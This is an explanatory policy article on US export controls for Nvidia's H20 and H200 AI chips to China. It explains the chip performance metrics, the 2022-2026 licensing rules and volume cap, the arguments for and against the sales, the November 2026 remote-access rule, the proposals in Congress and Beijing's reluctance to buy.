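# Selling older AI chips to China: the arguments for and against

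## What the chips are and how some came to be allowed

The United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions mostly affect Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for these chips, and its smaller rival AMD. They never closed the Chinese market completely. Nvidia kept designing weaker chips that stayed within the limits, and in 2025 President Trump's administration agreed to allow sales of two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. Nvidia had weakened the H20 for China, while the H200 is far stronger but no longer Nvidia's best. Both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which dates from 2022 and precedes the Blackwell and Rubin generations.

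### What an AI chip does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. The steps are simple and mostly independent, so a processor that does thousands of them at once is faster than one that does a few very quickly. Graphics processing units (GPUs), originally made for drawing images, work this way. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how Nvidia then adapted the GPU for AI. From 2017 it added "tensor cores", circuits that multiply and add small matrices; the first version did 64 multiply-and-add steps in each tick of the chip's clock. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to the processor hold the model's numbers and feed them in.

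Developers use the chips for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips process a huge body of data for weeks, adjusting a model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Inference is running the finished model for users. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that training is usually limited by processing power, the number of operations a chip can do per second, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory.

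The difference arises because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, but it does only about two operations with each weight, so the processor is idle most of the time. In training, the chip handles thousands of tokens together, so it uses each fetched weight far more and the arithmetic becomes the slow part. The idle time has grown worse over the years. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit processing power of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.4 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double.

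### How the export rules measure a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the export rules, boils processing power down to one figure, total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

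MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and multiplying by the length puts 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on a common scale. If a chip offers several lengths, the highest result counts.

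Nvidia's data sheet for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, but that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a matrix are zeros. The rule counts speed without the shortcut, which is half as high, at 1,979 trillion. Multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832, and the 16-bit speed gives the same result. For the H20, TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) reports 296 trillion operations per second from Nvidia's specifications, and IFP uses the same number for 8-bit work without sparsity. The TPP is then 296 × 8 = 2,368.

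| | H20 | H200 | H200 relative to H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion | 6.7 times |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 6.7 times |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 1.5 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s | 1.2 times |

A data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP reaches 4,800. For weaker chips, the requirement also depends on performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 2,400 needs a licence if its density reaches 1.6, and a chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 needs one if its density reaches 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it falls just short of needing a licence under these rules, almost certainly by design. The H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP says the H200 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold, evidently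 measuring from the lowest one, 1,600.

These thresholds restrict memory that a company sells separately, but they don't limit the memory bandwidth of a finished chip. Nvidia could therefore cut the H20's processing power severely and keep its memory fast. For a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on one chip for one user, the H200 would need about 15 milliseconds per token to read the weights and less than a tenth of a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H20 would need 17.5 milliseconds and about half a millisecond. It would therefore generate tokens at more than 80 percent of the H200's speed, despite having only 15 percent of the processing power.

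The H20 performs best in this case. Commercial services need more processing power because they handle many users at once, so the chip does more arithmetic each time it reads the model's weights. The first stage of inference, when the chip processes the user's question, also depends on processing power. Even so, IFP, which opposes H200 sales, grants that the H20 is highly competitive for its price in some inference work. The H20's handicap in processing power applies almost in full to training, and the H200 is such a large step up because it is strong there.

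TPP also favors the newest chips because it gives full credit for 4-bit calculations, which Blackwell chips can do and Hopper chips cannot. On that basis, Del Sozzo and colleagues find that Nvidia's B300, the top Blackwell chip, has 3.5 times the H200's performance. IFP's figures for complete servers give a ratio of about 2.3 at 8 bits. Which ratio is right depends on whether developers can train good models with 4-bit arithmetic. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading company doing so in a way that used Blackwell's extra speed.

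### From the 2022 controls to the H200

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, citing the use of advanced chips in weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance. The broader aim, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) quotes in *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, was to keep "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. That goal is more demanding than denying chips to the Chinese army, because it makes ordinary commercial progress in China a concern too. Opponents judge the later sales against this broader aim.

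The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips that could carry at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its newer H100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, which were much the same chips with slower connections. Slower connections hamper training, where thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, but engineers can work around some of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did so with a few thousand H800s, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues.

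A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from November 2023, replaced the earlier test with simpler limits on processing power and density. It also set a presumption of denial for China, meaning that officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The rule took the A800 and H800 off the market, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits. The Biden administration did not object to such chips in principle. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while keeping the best ones back.

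In January 2025, days before leaving office, the same administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, and the law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2025) advised clients that the earlier rules still applied. A year later the department had still not formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. Del Sozzo and colleagues treat the rule as in force and present today's thresholds as part of it. The rule's status matters little for sales to China, because the TPP and density thresholds date from October 2023 and do not depend on it.

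The Trump administration at first restricted sales more tightly than its predecessor. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, although the chip was within the published thresholds. Three months later it reversed that decision, after what Becher describes as intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and also cleared AMD's comparable MI308. Under terms that followed in August, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chips in China, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Semafor's *Debatable* (2025).

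The next request was for the B30A, a Blackwell chip that would have offered about half the performance of the B300 at about half the price, so two would have roughly matched one B300. Trump refused in November 2025, saying that only the United States would have the most advanced chips. On 8 December he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that this cut the gap in TPP between the best American chip and the best one that could be sold to China from 23.6 times to 3.5 times, the same as the original 2022 rule would have left.

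The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed in January and moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change did not guarantee deliveries. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. According to AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'*, the Commerce Department did not approve sales to ten large Chinese technology firms until May.

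### The two cases

Both sides agree that the H200 is a good chip and that Chinese companies want it. They disagree mainly about what would happen in China without it.

Supporters expect Chinese chipmakers to fill the gap if American companies don't sell to China. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made this argument for the H20 in the summer of 2025. Semafor quotes him as saying that if China does not buy American chips, "they're innovating and making their own chips". Huang, whose company stands to earn the revenue, wants to sell China better chips as the technology advances. Sacks backed the H200 decision, and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".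 *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest case. It argues that sales take money from Chinese competitors such as Huawei and pay for Nvidia's next generation of chips. They also keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, the Nvidia software platform for which most AI code is written, and programmers who leave it may not return. ITIF considers the risk small because the H200 is not the best American chip and China already has computing power to spare. It does not see the sales as a concession, and it objects to the 25 percent fee because it thinks the fee weakens the American seller.

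Opponents reply that Chinese chipmakers cannot fill the gap, at least for some years, so each chip sold adds to China's computing power. McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the Pentagon and the National Security Council, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, and that computing power is the one American advantage left. He argues that withholding only the newest chips does not protect this advantage, because buyers can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. He also points to Huawei's published plans, in which its 2026 chips have less processing power than its best 2025 chip. IFP expects no Huawei chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027, and thinks China will keep building its own industry whatever the United States sells. Against the claim that China has computing power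 to spare, McGuire cites the head of DeepSeek and China's premier, Li Qiang, who have both named the lack of American chips as a constraint. The opposition crosses party lines. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said the sales risked "turbocharging China's bid for technological and military dominance", and Jeff Smith of the conservative Heritage Foundation called them a colossal mistake. But in *Don't Feed the Beast*, Smith (2025) also says the controls would need re-evaluation if China could make competitive chips reliably and on a comparable scale.

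## How a government can limit the sales

A government that allows some sales has to decide which chips can be sold, how many, to whom and at what price. The United States made these decisions for the H200 in January 2026, through a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and a presidential proclamation on import duties. Analysts have proposed other ways to limit sales, and by December 2026 both the administration and Congress were tightening the controls again.

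### The January 2026 rule

Under the rule, Nvidia still needs a licence to ship H200s to China. The Commerce, State, Energy and Defense departments all have a say in each application, according to *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China* (Phillips-Robins, 2025). Phillips-Robins wrote it at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after advising Commerce Secretary Raimondo on export controls. Officials now judge an application on its merits if the chip stays under two ceilings and the seller provides nine certifications. Otherwise, the presumption of denial still applies.

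The Bureau of Industry and Security set the ceilings at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s), and a chip must be below both to qualify. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832 and 4,800 GB/s, reaches about three-quarters of each. The rule also names AMD's MI325X as qualifying. The B30A, the Blackwell chip that Trump refused in November 2025, would not qualify, because at half the performance of a B300 its TPP would be roughly 27,700.

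Unlike the older thresholds, the rule also limits memory bandwidth. It counts all the memory attached to the processor, so a chipmaker can't meet the limit by moving memory off the package. The seller must also report the chip's memory capacity, power consumption and the speed of its connections to other chips, but the rule doesn't limit these. The lack of a limit on connection speed matters most for training.

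Some of the certifications protect American customers. The seller must show that exports to China will not delay any existing or new American order for its advanced chips, including models it does not sell to China. It must also show that production for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users, a promise that is hard to check when factories are full.

Other certifications cover who will use the chips. The buyer cannot be a military or intelligence body, or work on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and it cannot give such users remote access. The seller has to describe the data centre's physical security and its procedures for checking customers. If the data centre rents out computing power, the seller must list the intended remote users who are in, or whose parent companies are in, China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea,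 Cuba or Venezuela. The operator may not give users not named in the application the weights of models trained on the chips, unless BIS agrees. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, though much of the information has to come from the Chinese buyer.

The easier standard covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces the presumption of denial, so the company has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips in Singapore. This difference seems to fit a policy of approving particular sales to particular sites better than one of limiting Chinese access to computing power in general.

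BIS also says the conditions are meant to stop China's advanced computing power from overtaking what the United States has or can supply. This goal is much weaker than the 2022 aim of keeping as large a lead as possible. A sale that reduced the American lead from ten times China's computing power to twice as much would be consistent with the new goal but not with the 2022 one.

### The volume cap

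One of the nine certifications limits quantity. The seller must show that the total TPP of a chip exported to China and Macau is no more than half the total TPP of the same chip shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.

Suppose that Nvidia has shipped one million H200s for use in the United States. Their combined TPP is 1,000,000 × 15,832, or about 15.8 billion. The cap on sales to China is half of that, 7.9 billion, which equals 500,000 H200s. Because the chip is the same in both countries, TPP cancels out, and China can receive one H200 for every two shipped for American use. If American customers then take another 200,000, the cap rises to 600,000. It never falls, because chips that American companies have scrapped still count.

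It is not entirely clear whether the cap applies to each licence separately or to all licences together. The regulation limits the aggregate exported to China, which suggests a running total. If Nvidia had already sent 400,000 H200s, it could send only 100,000 more in the first case above. The law firm Covington (2026) summarizes the limit as applying to chips "exported under the license", which, taken literally, would give each licence its own 50 percent cap. The running total is the more natural reading, and the only one that would limit a company's total exports if it applied repeatedly.

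The rule sets a separate allowance for each product but does not limit the total. As an invented example, suppose American customers have received one million H200s, two million of the older H100s and 200,000 MI325Xs. China could then buy half as many of each, or 1.6 million chips altogether. The rule also does not account for the chips China makes, smuggles or rents abroad.

A chip designed only for China has no US sales, so a cap of half of US sales allows none to be sold to China. According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have already been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The cap therefore blocks Nvidia's earlier approach of designing chips just for China, at least for chips that need this kind of licence.

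American purchases of newer chips don't increase the allowance for old ones. As American companies move to Blackwell and Rubin, they will buy fewer H200s, and the H200 allowance will level off. But if the administration raised the TPP ceiling to admit Blackwell chips, the same 50 percent limit would allow China to buy much more computing power. If American customers bought one million B300s, China could buy 500,000, equal in TPP to 1.75 million H200s. If every American chip became eligible and China bought its full allowance, the American lead in installed chips could be at most two to one, before counting China's own production.

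*The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) calls the cap a step in the right direction but probably too generous. It estimates that the cap could allow sales of up to two million H200s, which implies about four million shipped in the United States. At that level, the cap would hardly restrict Chinese buyers at first, since they had reportedly ordered a little over two million. Sales would instead be limited by the number of licences officials chose to grant.

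### Why the chips pass through the United States

Nvidia and AMD rely on contract manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, so the most direct route to a Chinese customer does not pass through the United States. The January rule closes that route by keeping exports from other countries under the presumption of denial and requiring an independent laboratory to check every shipment in the United States before it goes to China.

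The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample of the chips if it picks the sample itself. It must confirm that the chip's processing power, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed do not exceed what the seller declared. BIS must receive the laboratory's certificate before the chips can be exported. If BIS withdraws its approval of a laboratory, the seller loses access to case-by-case review until it finds another.

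Testing would catch a seller who shipped a stronger chip under a weaker chip's name. It also brings the chips through American customs, where the government can charge a duty on them. Covington explains that the proclamation of 14 January 2026 put a 25 percent duty on imports of certain advanced chips, defined by limits similar to those in the BIS rule. The duty applies unless the import helps build up the American technology supply chain, so it would presumably apply to H200s that enter only for testing and then go on to China.

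Trump had announced in December that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government chose an import duty instead of charging exports directly. An import duty is a percentage of the value declared at customs, which can differ from the revenue. If Nvidia declared $24,000 for a chip and later sold it for $30,000, a 25 percent duty would be $6,000, or 20 percent of the revenue.

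ITIF objected to the 25 percent charge before the government turned it into a duty. ITIF wants the sales to win customers from Huawei and pay for better American chips, and a charge makes one or the other harder. If Nvidia absorbs the charge, it has less to spend on research. If Nvidia passes it on, buyers have more reason to choose a Chinese chip, while Beijing is spending tens of billions of dollars to support its own chipmakers. ITIF would rather American negotiators press China to open its market than demand a share of the sales.

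The duty could substantially reduce the H200's value for money. Phillips-Robins and Tan put the chip's processing power 32 percent above that of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip when they wrote. If the two chips cost the same before the duty, and the buyer paid all of it, the H200's advantage in processing power per dollar would shrink from 32 percent to about 6 percent. The H200 would still have more memory bandwidth and better software, and a buyer who cannot get enough Huawei chips will probably pay anyway. ITIF's objection is therefore strongest where Huawei can supply the customer. If opponents of the sales are right that Chinese factories will not meet demand for years, the duty mainly moves money from Nvidia or its customers to the US Treasury and does little to reduce the number of chips sold.

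### Other ways to set the limit

Phillips-Robins argued in December 2025, a month before the rule, that the number of chips sold mattered far more than which chip was sold. In his view, a few hundred thousand H200s would help the companies that bought them but leave the United States well ahead, while several million could threaten that lead. He also expected a small number of H200s to replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled in or used remotely.

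The government can limit total sales without a new rule. Phillips-Robins notes that the Commerce Department can set a maximum number of chips and an expiry date in each licence, and can revoke the licence later. He thought the administration might handle chip sales to China as it had handled those to the Gulf. In May 2025 Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates partnerships involving millions of Nvidia chips. The first approvals took six months and covered 35,000 chips. The delay was due partly to security concerns and partly to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who reportedly wanted the Emirates to make promised investments first.

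This design is weak because it depends on officials wanting to move slowly. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. Approved sales may not all lead to deliveries, and large approvals don't prove that officials reviewed the applications carelessly, but they do suggest that sales may not be as slow and small as expected. Revoking a licence also has limited effect, because it can't recover chips that have already been shipped.

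In their April 2026 article, Phillips-Robins and Tan proposed firmer limits on quality and quantity. For quality, they would allow American chips up to the level of the best Chinese chip on wide sale. This ceiling would rise only when China's own chips got better, whereas the January ceilings follow American products and may rise as Nvidia's range improves. Under the proposal, Nvidia could compete with Huawei on equal terms, and Chinese developers would not automatically benefit from American progress. Prototypes and chips made in tiny numbers would not count, so a Chinese company could not raise the ceiling by showing off a single fast chip.

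A limit pegged to the 910C would be much stricter. Their figures put the H200 32 percent above the 910C in processing power and 50 percent above it in memory bandwidth, so the 910C must have a TPP of about 12,000 and a bandwidth of about 3,200 GB/s. The H200 would exceed both limits. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368, would be well under the limit on processing power, but its 4,000 GB/s would exceed a limit on memory bandwidth. A government that uses a peg therefore has to decide which kinds of performance to match. If it included both, Nvidia would have to design another chip for China, and the January cap would not allow any sales of that chip.

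To limit the quantity sold, Phillips-Robins and Tan would set a target for the American lead in installed computing power. They estimate that the current ratio is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1, and suggest a target of about 8 or 9 to 1. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version in which sales stop whenever the ratio falls below 10 to 1 and can resume when it rises again.

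To illustrate the difference, suppose American computing power is 100 today and China's is 10. Over the next year, the American total grows to 200, while China adds 5 without any licensed imports and reaches 15.

| Limit | Highest Chinese total | Room for licensed sales |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 (Moolenaar) | 20 | 5 |
| 9 to 1 | 22.2 | 7.2 |
| 8 to 1 | 25 | 10 |
| January cap, if eligible chips make up 20 of the American 200 | No limit | 10 |
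| January cap, if eligible chips make up 100 of the American 200 | No limit | 50 |

In the last case China would reach 65 and the American lead would fall to about 3 to 1. The January cap can be as strict as a ratio of 8 to 1 or far looser, depending on how many American products are eligible. A ratio would also allow fewer American sales if China made more chips of its own, just when Nvidia would most want to compete.

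The ratio is hard to measure. Officials would have to estimate China's installed chips, factory output, legal imports and smuggling, as well as how long chips last. For Huawei's 2025 production alone, Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a government estimate of 200,000 AI chips and one of about 800,000 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Whether Moolenaar's rule allowed any sales would depend on the estimate of the current ratio. The rule would allow none at 9 to 1, but at 12 to 1 China could add a fifth to its computing power before reaching the limit.

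Moolenaar would have the intelligence agencies produce an estimate each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are set up for such commercial work, and note that an error in a yearly figure would affect a year's worth of orders. Those chips would then stay in use for several years. They suggest drawing on industry sources too, and choosing the target according to which mistake would be worse. A government that fears underestimating China should aim for a higher ratio, and one that fears losing harmless sales should accept a lower one. Setting the target therefore takes some judgement, but the design still puts a number on the American lead, which neither the January rule nor a series of individual licences does.

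### Renting chips instead of selling them

Under all these designs, the United States gives up control of a chip once it is in China. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares selling a chip to selling a generator. The manufacturer can't control what the owner powers with it, and the owner can later replace it with another make. A power company, by contrast, keeps control of the supply and the price. The article recommends that the United States act more like the power company by renting out computing power over the internet or selling access to American models and applications.

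Renting has an advantage over a revocable licence because the owner of the data centre can cut off a customer who already has access. It also leaves no chips in China. But a customer can train a model on rented chips and keep the weights after the contract ends. An hour on a rented H200 adds about as much to what Chinese companies can build this year as an hour on one they own, though renting is clearly safer if the concern is how much computing power China will have in five years.

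For most of the period of chip controls, the American government did not restrict renting. The law firm Wiley traces this to advice BIS gave in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in Malaysia, and the rental did not count toward the January cap.

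BIS first dealt with chips that China-based companies might own abroad, confirming on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement covered their foreign subsidiaries. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), the retreat from the AI Diffusion Rule had left this unclear. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

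A rule on renting followed on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, in any other country under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The rule defines significant as a combined TPP of more than 12 million.

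Each H200 counts for 15,832, so that limit allows up to 757 of them, or about 217 B300s. The largest models now take tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train, according to Phillips-Robins, so the limit allows ordinary business use but not training at that scale. An operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they share resources as a single system. A Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators, which would work for inference or small experiments but poorly for training a large model.

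The rule also applies after the first sale. If an operator in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, the change of use can require a licence. The rule still applies when an American chip is inside a foreign-made server. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements could be challenged. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027.

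BIS went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, requiring a licence for advanced chips whether or not a Chinese customer is involved. It cited the risk that buyers there would divert the chips. American operators can be exempt if the seller reports the shipments. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the administration stopped enforcing it.

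Just Security regards renting as a safer substitute for selling. The November rule instead rests on the assumption that the two should face similar limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule aims to bring the treatment of remote access closer to existing controls on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The two positions are partly compatible. The rule requires a licence but does not ban renting, so officials could still approve rentals that they preferred to sales. It also applies mainly to data centres outside the United States, so American companies could still rent out chips at home.

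BIS issued the rule, but according to the press release, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month. He returned after Trump intervened on his behalf. Nash reports that by late November, federal investigators were examining whether chips had reached China illegally, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies.

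### What Congress has proposed

Members of both parties responded by trying to write limits into law, which a later administration could not simply reverse. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bill includes three measures restricting exports of chips and the machines that make them. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass them within days. As of 9 December, the bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

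The three measures address different weaknesses in the present system. The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block licences for advanced AI chips, much as it can with arms sales. The original Chip Security Act would require exported chips to include a way of checking their location, which would help officials find smuggled ones. The Match Act deals with chipmaking equipment and so with China's ability to make its own chips. Negotiators may have changed the details. Unlike Moolenaar's proposal, none of the three original versions sets a target for the overall American lead.

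The January rule appears to remain in force, because Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes made by the November rule does not include the licensing policy for the H200. A Chinese company can still seek H200s for a data centre in China through case-by-case review. A foreign data centre also needs a licence to rent the company more than 757 of them. If the review procedure in the AI Overwatch Act became law, officials could no longer decide on the largest H200 sales alone. Further pressure is likely even without the Act. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* reports that they are already investigating Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers and the administration's decisions to license them.

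## How Beijing responded and how many chips were delivered

Supporters and opponents of the sales both assumed that China would buy many chips. If it bought few, Nvidia would earn little and gain little hold over Chinese programmers, but China's computing power would not grow much either. An American licence allows Nvidia to sell, but the Chinese government decides what enters the country. In 2025 and 2026 it let in far fewer chips than Chinese companies wanted.

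### The H20 in 2025

A representative of one Chinese cloud company, quoted in Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, said such companies had once been willing to pay a premium for the H20. After Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators quickly gave these companies reasons not to buy it, as Wang and Delach recount in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a report on the Chinese debate for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That month the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20. State media warned that foreign chips might contain hidden functions for spying on users, tracking the chips or shutting them down. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. In August a commentary in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, questioned how China could trust Nvidia without convincing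 proof.

The regulator's concern had some basis, since members of Congress were proposing that exported chips include a way to check their location. But a proposal for future chips is not evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

Beijing did not announce a ban. When a Reuters reporter asked whether it had told companies to avoid the H20, especially for government or national security work, a foreign ministry spokesman said he was not aware of any such instruction. Asked about the reopened sales, the commerce ministry complained about American guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips.

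Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter covered by its November 2025 earnings call, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) gives total revenue for the quarter as $57 billion. Nvidia said that large orders had never materialized, and blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition in China. These two causes are hard to separate, because the best Chinese chips by then performed about as well as the H20, according to the cloud company's representative. A buyer could therefore obey the government without losing much performance. The H200 is a better test of what Beijing wants, because China had no chip as good.

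### The debate over the H200

Soon after Trump announced the H200 decision on 8 December 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the industry ministry called in Alibaba and other large technology companies to ask how many H200s they needed. Geopolitechs reports that officials regarded any purchases as a temporary way to ease the shortage of training chips. They considered tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought, and planned to convey their decision through "window guidance", meaning private instructions to companies. In public, the foreign ministry said only that China had always favored mutually beneficial cooperation, which Geopolitechs considered notably warmer than the response to the H20.

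The case for buying was that Chinese companies needed computing power immediately. Even the official *People's Daily* acknowledged in a July 2025 interview, cited by Wang and Delach, that the Nvidia chip then available to China was inadequate for training models with a trillion weights. (Wang and Delach call this chip the H200, but it was almost certainly the H20.) Zhang Binlei, chief analyst at Zhenxin Hui, told the business magazine *Caixin* that Chinese internet companies still needed Nvidia's chips to train large models, so sales would benefit both countries. An analyst at a chip design firm added that much existing code was written for Hopper chips, so companies could use the H200 almost immediately.

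The cloud company's representative said companies could buy both American and Chinese chips and train on them in parallel while Chinese chips caught up. He also dismissed the fear of depending on Nvidia forever, pointing out that China had once imported all its computers and later made its own. Alibaba seems to have pursued both kinds of chip. It wanted H200s, but in early 2026 it also released its own AI chip, the Zhenwu 810E.

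Opponents of importing the chips cared more about securing future supply. Their best evidence was that Washington had cut off H20 sales without warning in April 2025, after Chinese companies had built systems around the chip. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that temporarily loosening export controls could not restore trust. Xiang Ligang, a prominent telecommunications commentator, said that the United States could approve sales today and ban them again tomorrow. He expected China to allow "only a tiny amount of imports".

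Hu Xijin, a well-known media figure, was less absolute. He called the H200 offer a "strategy in plain sight" to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips and make China less eager to develop its own. But he accepted limited purchases, provided every order sped up China's technological progress. Huang and Sacks have both defended the sales in similar terms, as a way to keep China reliant on American technology. That argument may persuade people in Washington, but it also helps those in Beijing who want to refuse the chips.

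Some of Xiang's other arguments were weaker. He said China would refuse the H200 as it had refused the H20, because the two were essentially the same hardware. Both are Hopper chips, but the H200 has 6.7 times the processing power. He also thought Nvidia's finances would suffer if China didn't take its unsold stock. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data-centre products, 110 percent more than a year earlier, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 percent of the total.

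Xiang claimed that China had no chip shortage and that some data centres even stood partly idle. He suggested linking existing centres into a national network. A second cloud company told *Caixin* that there was still an overall shortage for training large models. Both could be right, because spare capacity scattered across many sites is of little use for training. A semiconductor consultant estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million GPUs.

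### From orders to deliveries

By spring 2026, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered a little over two million H200s, the figure Phillips-Robins and Tan used in their proposal for limiting sales. These orders probably show how many chips companies wanted more than how many they had committed to buy. According to Wang and Delach, Beijing had authorized 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent early in the year, but the companies had not yet turned the approvals into purchase orders.

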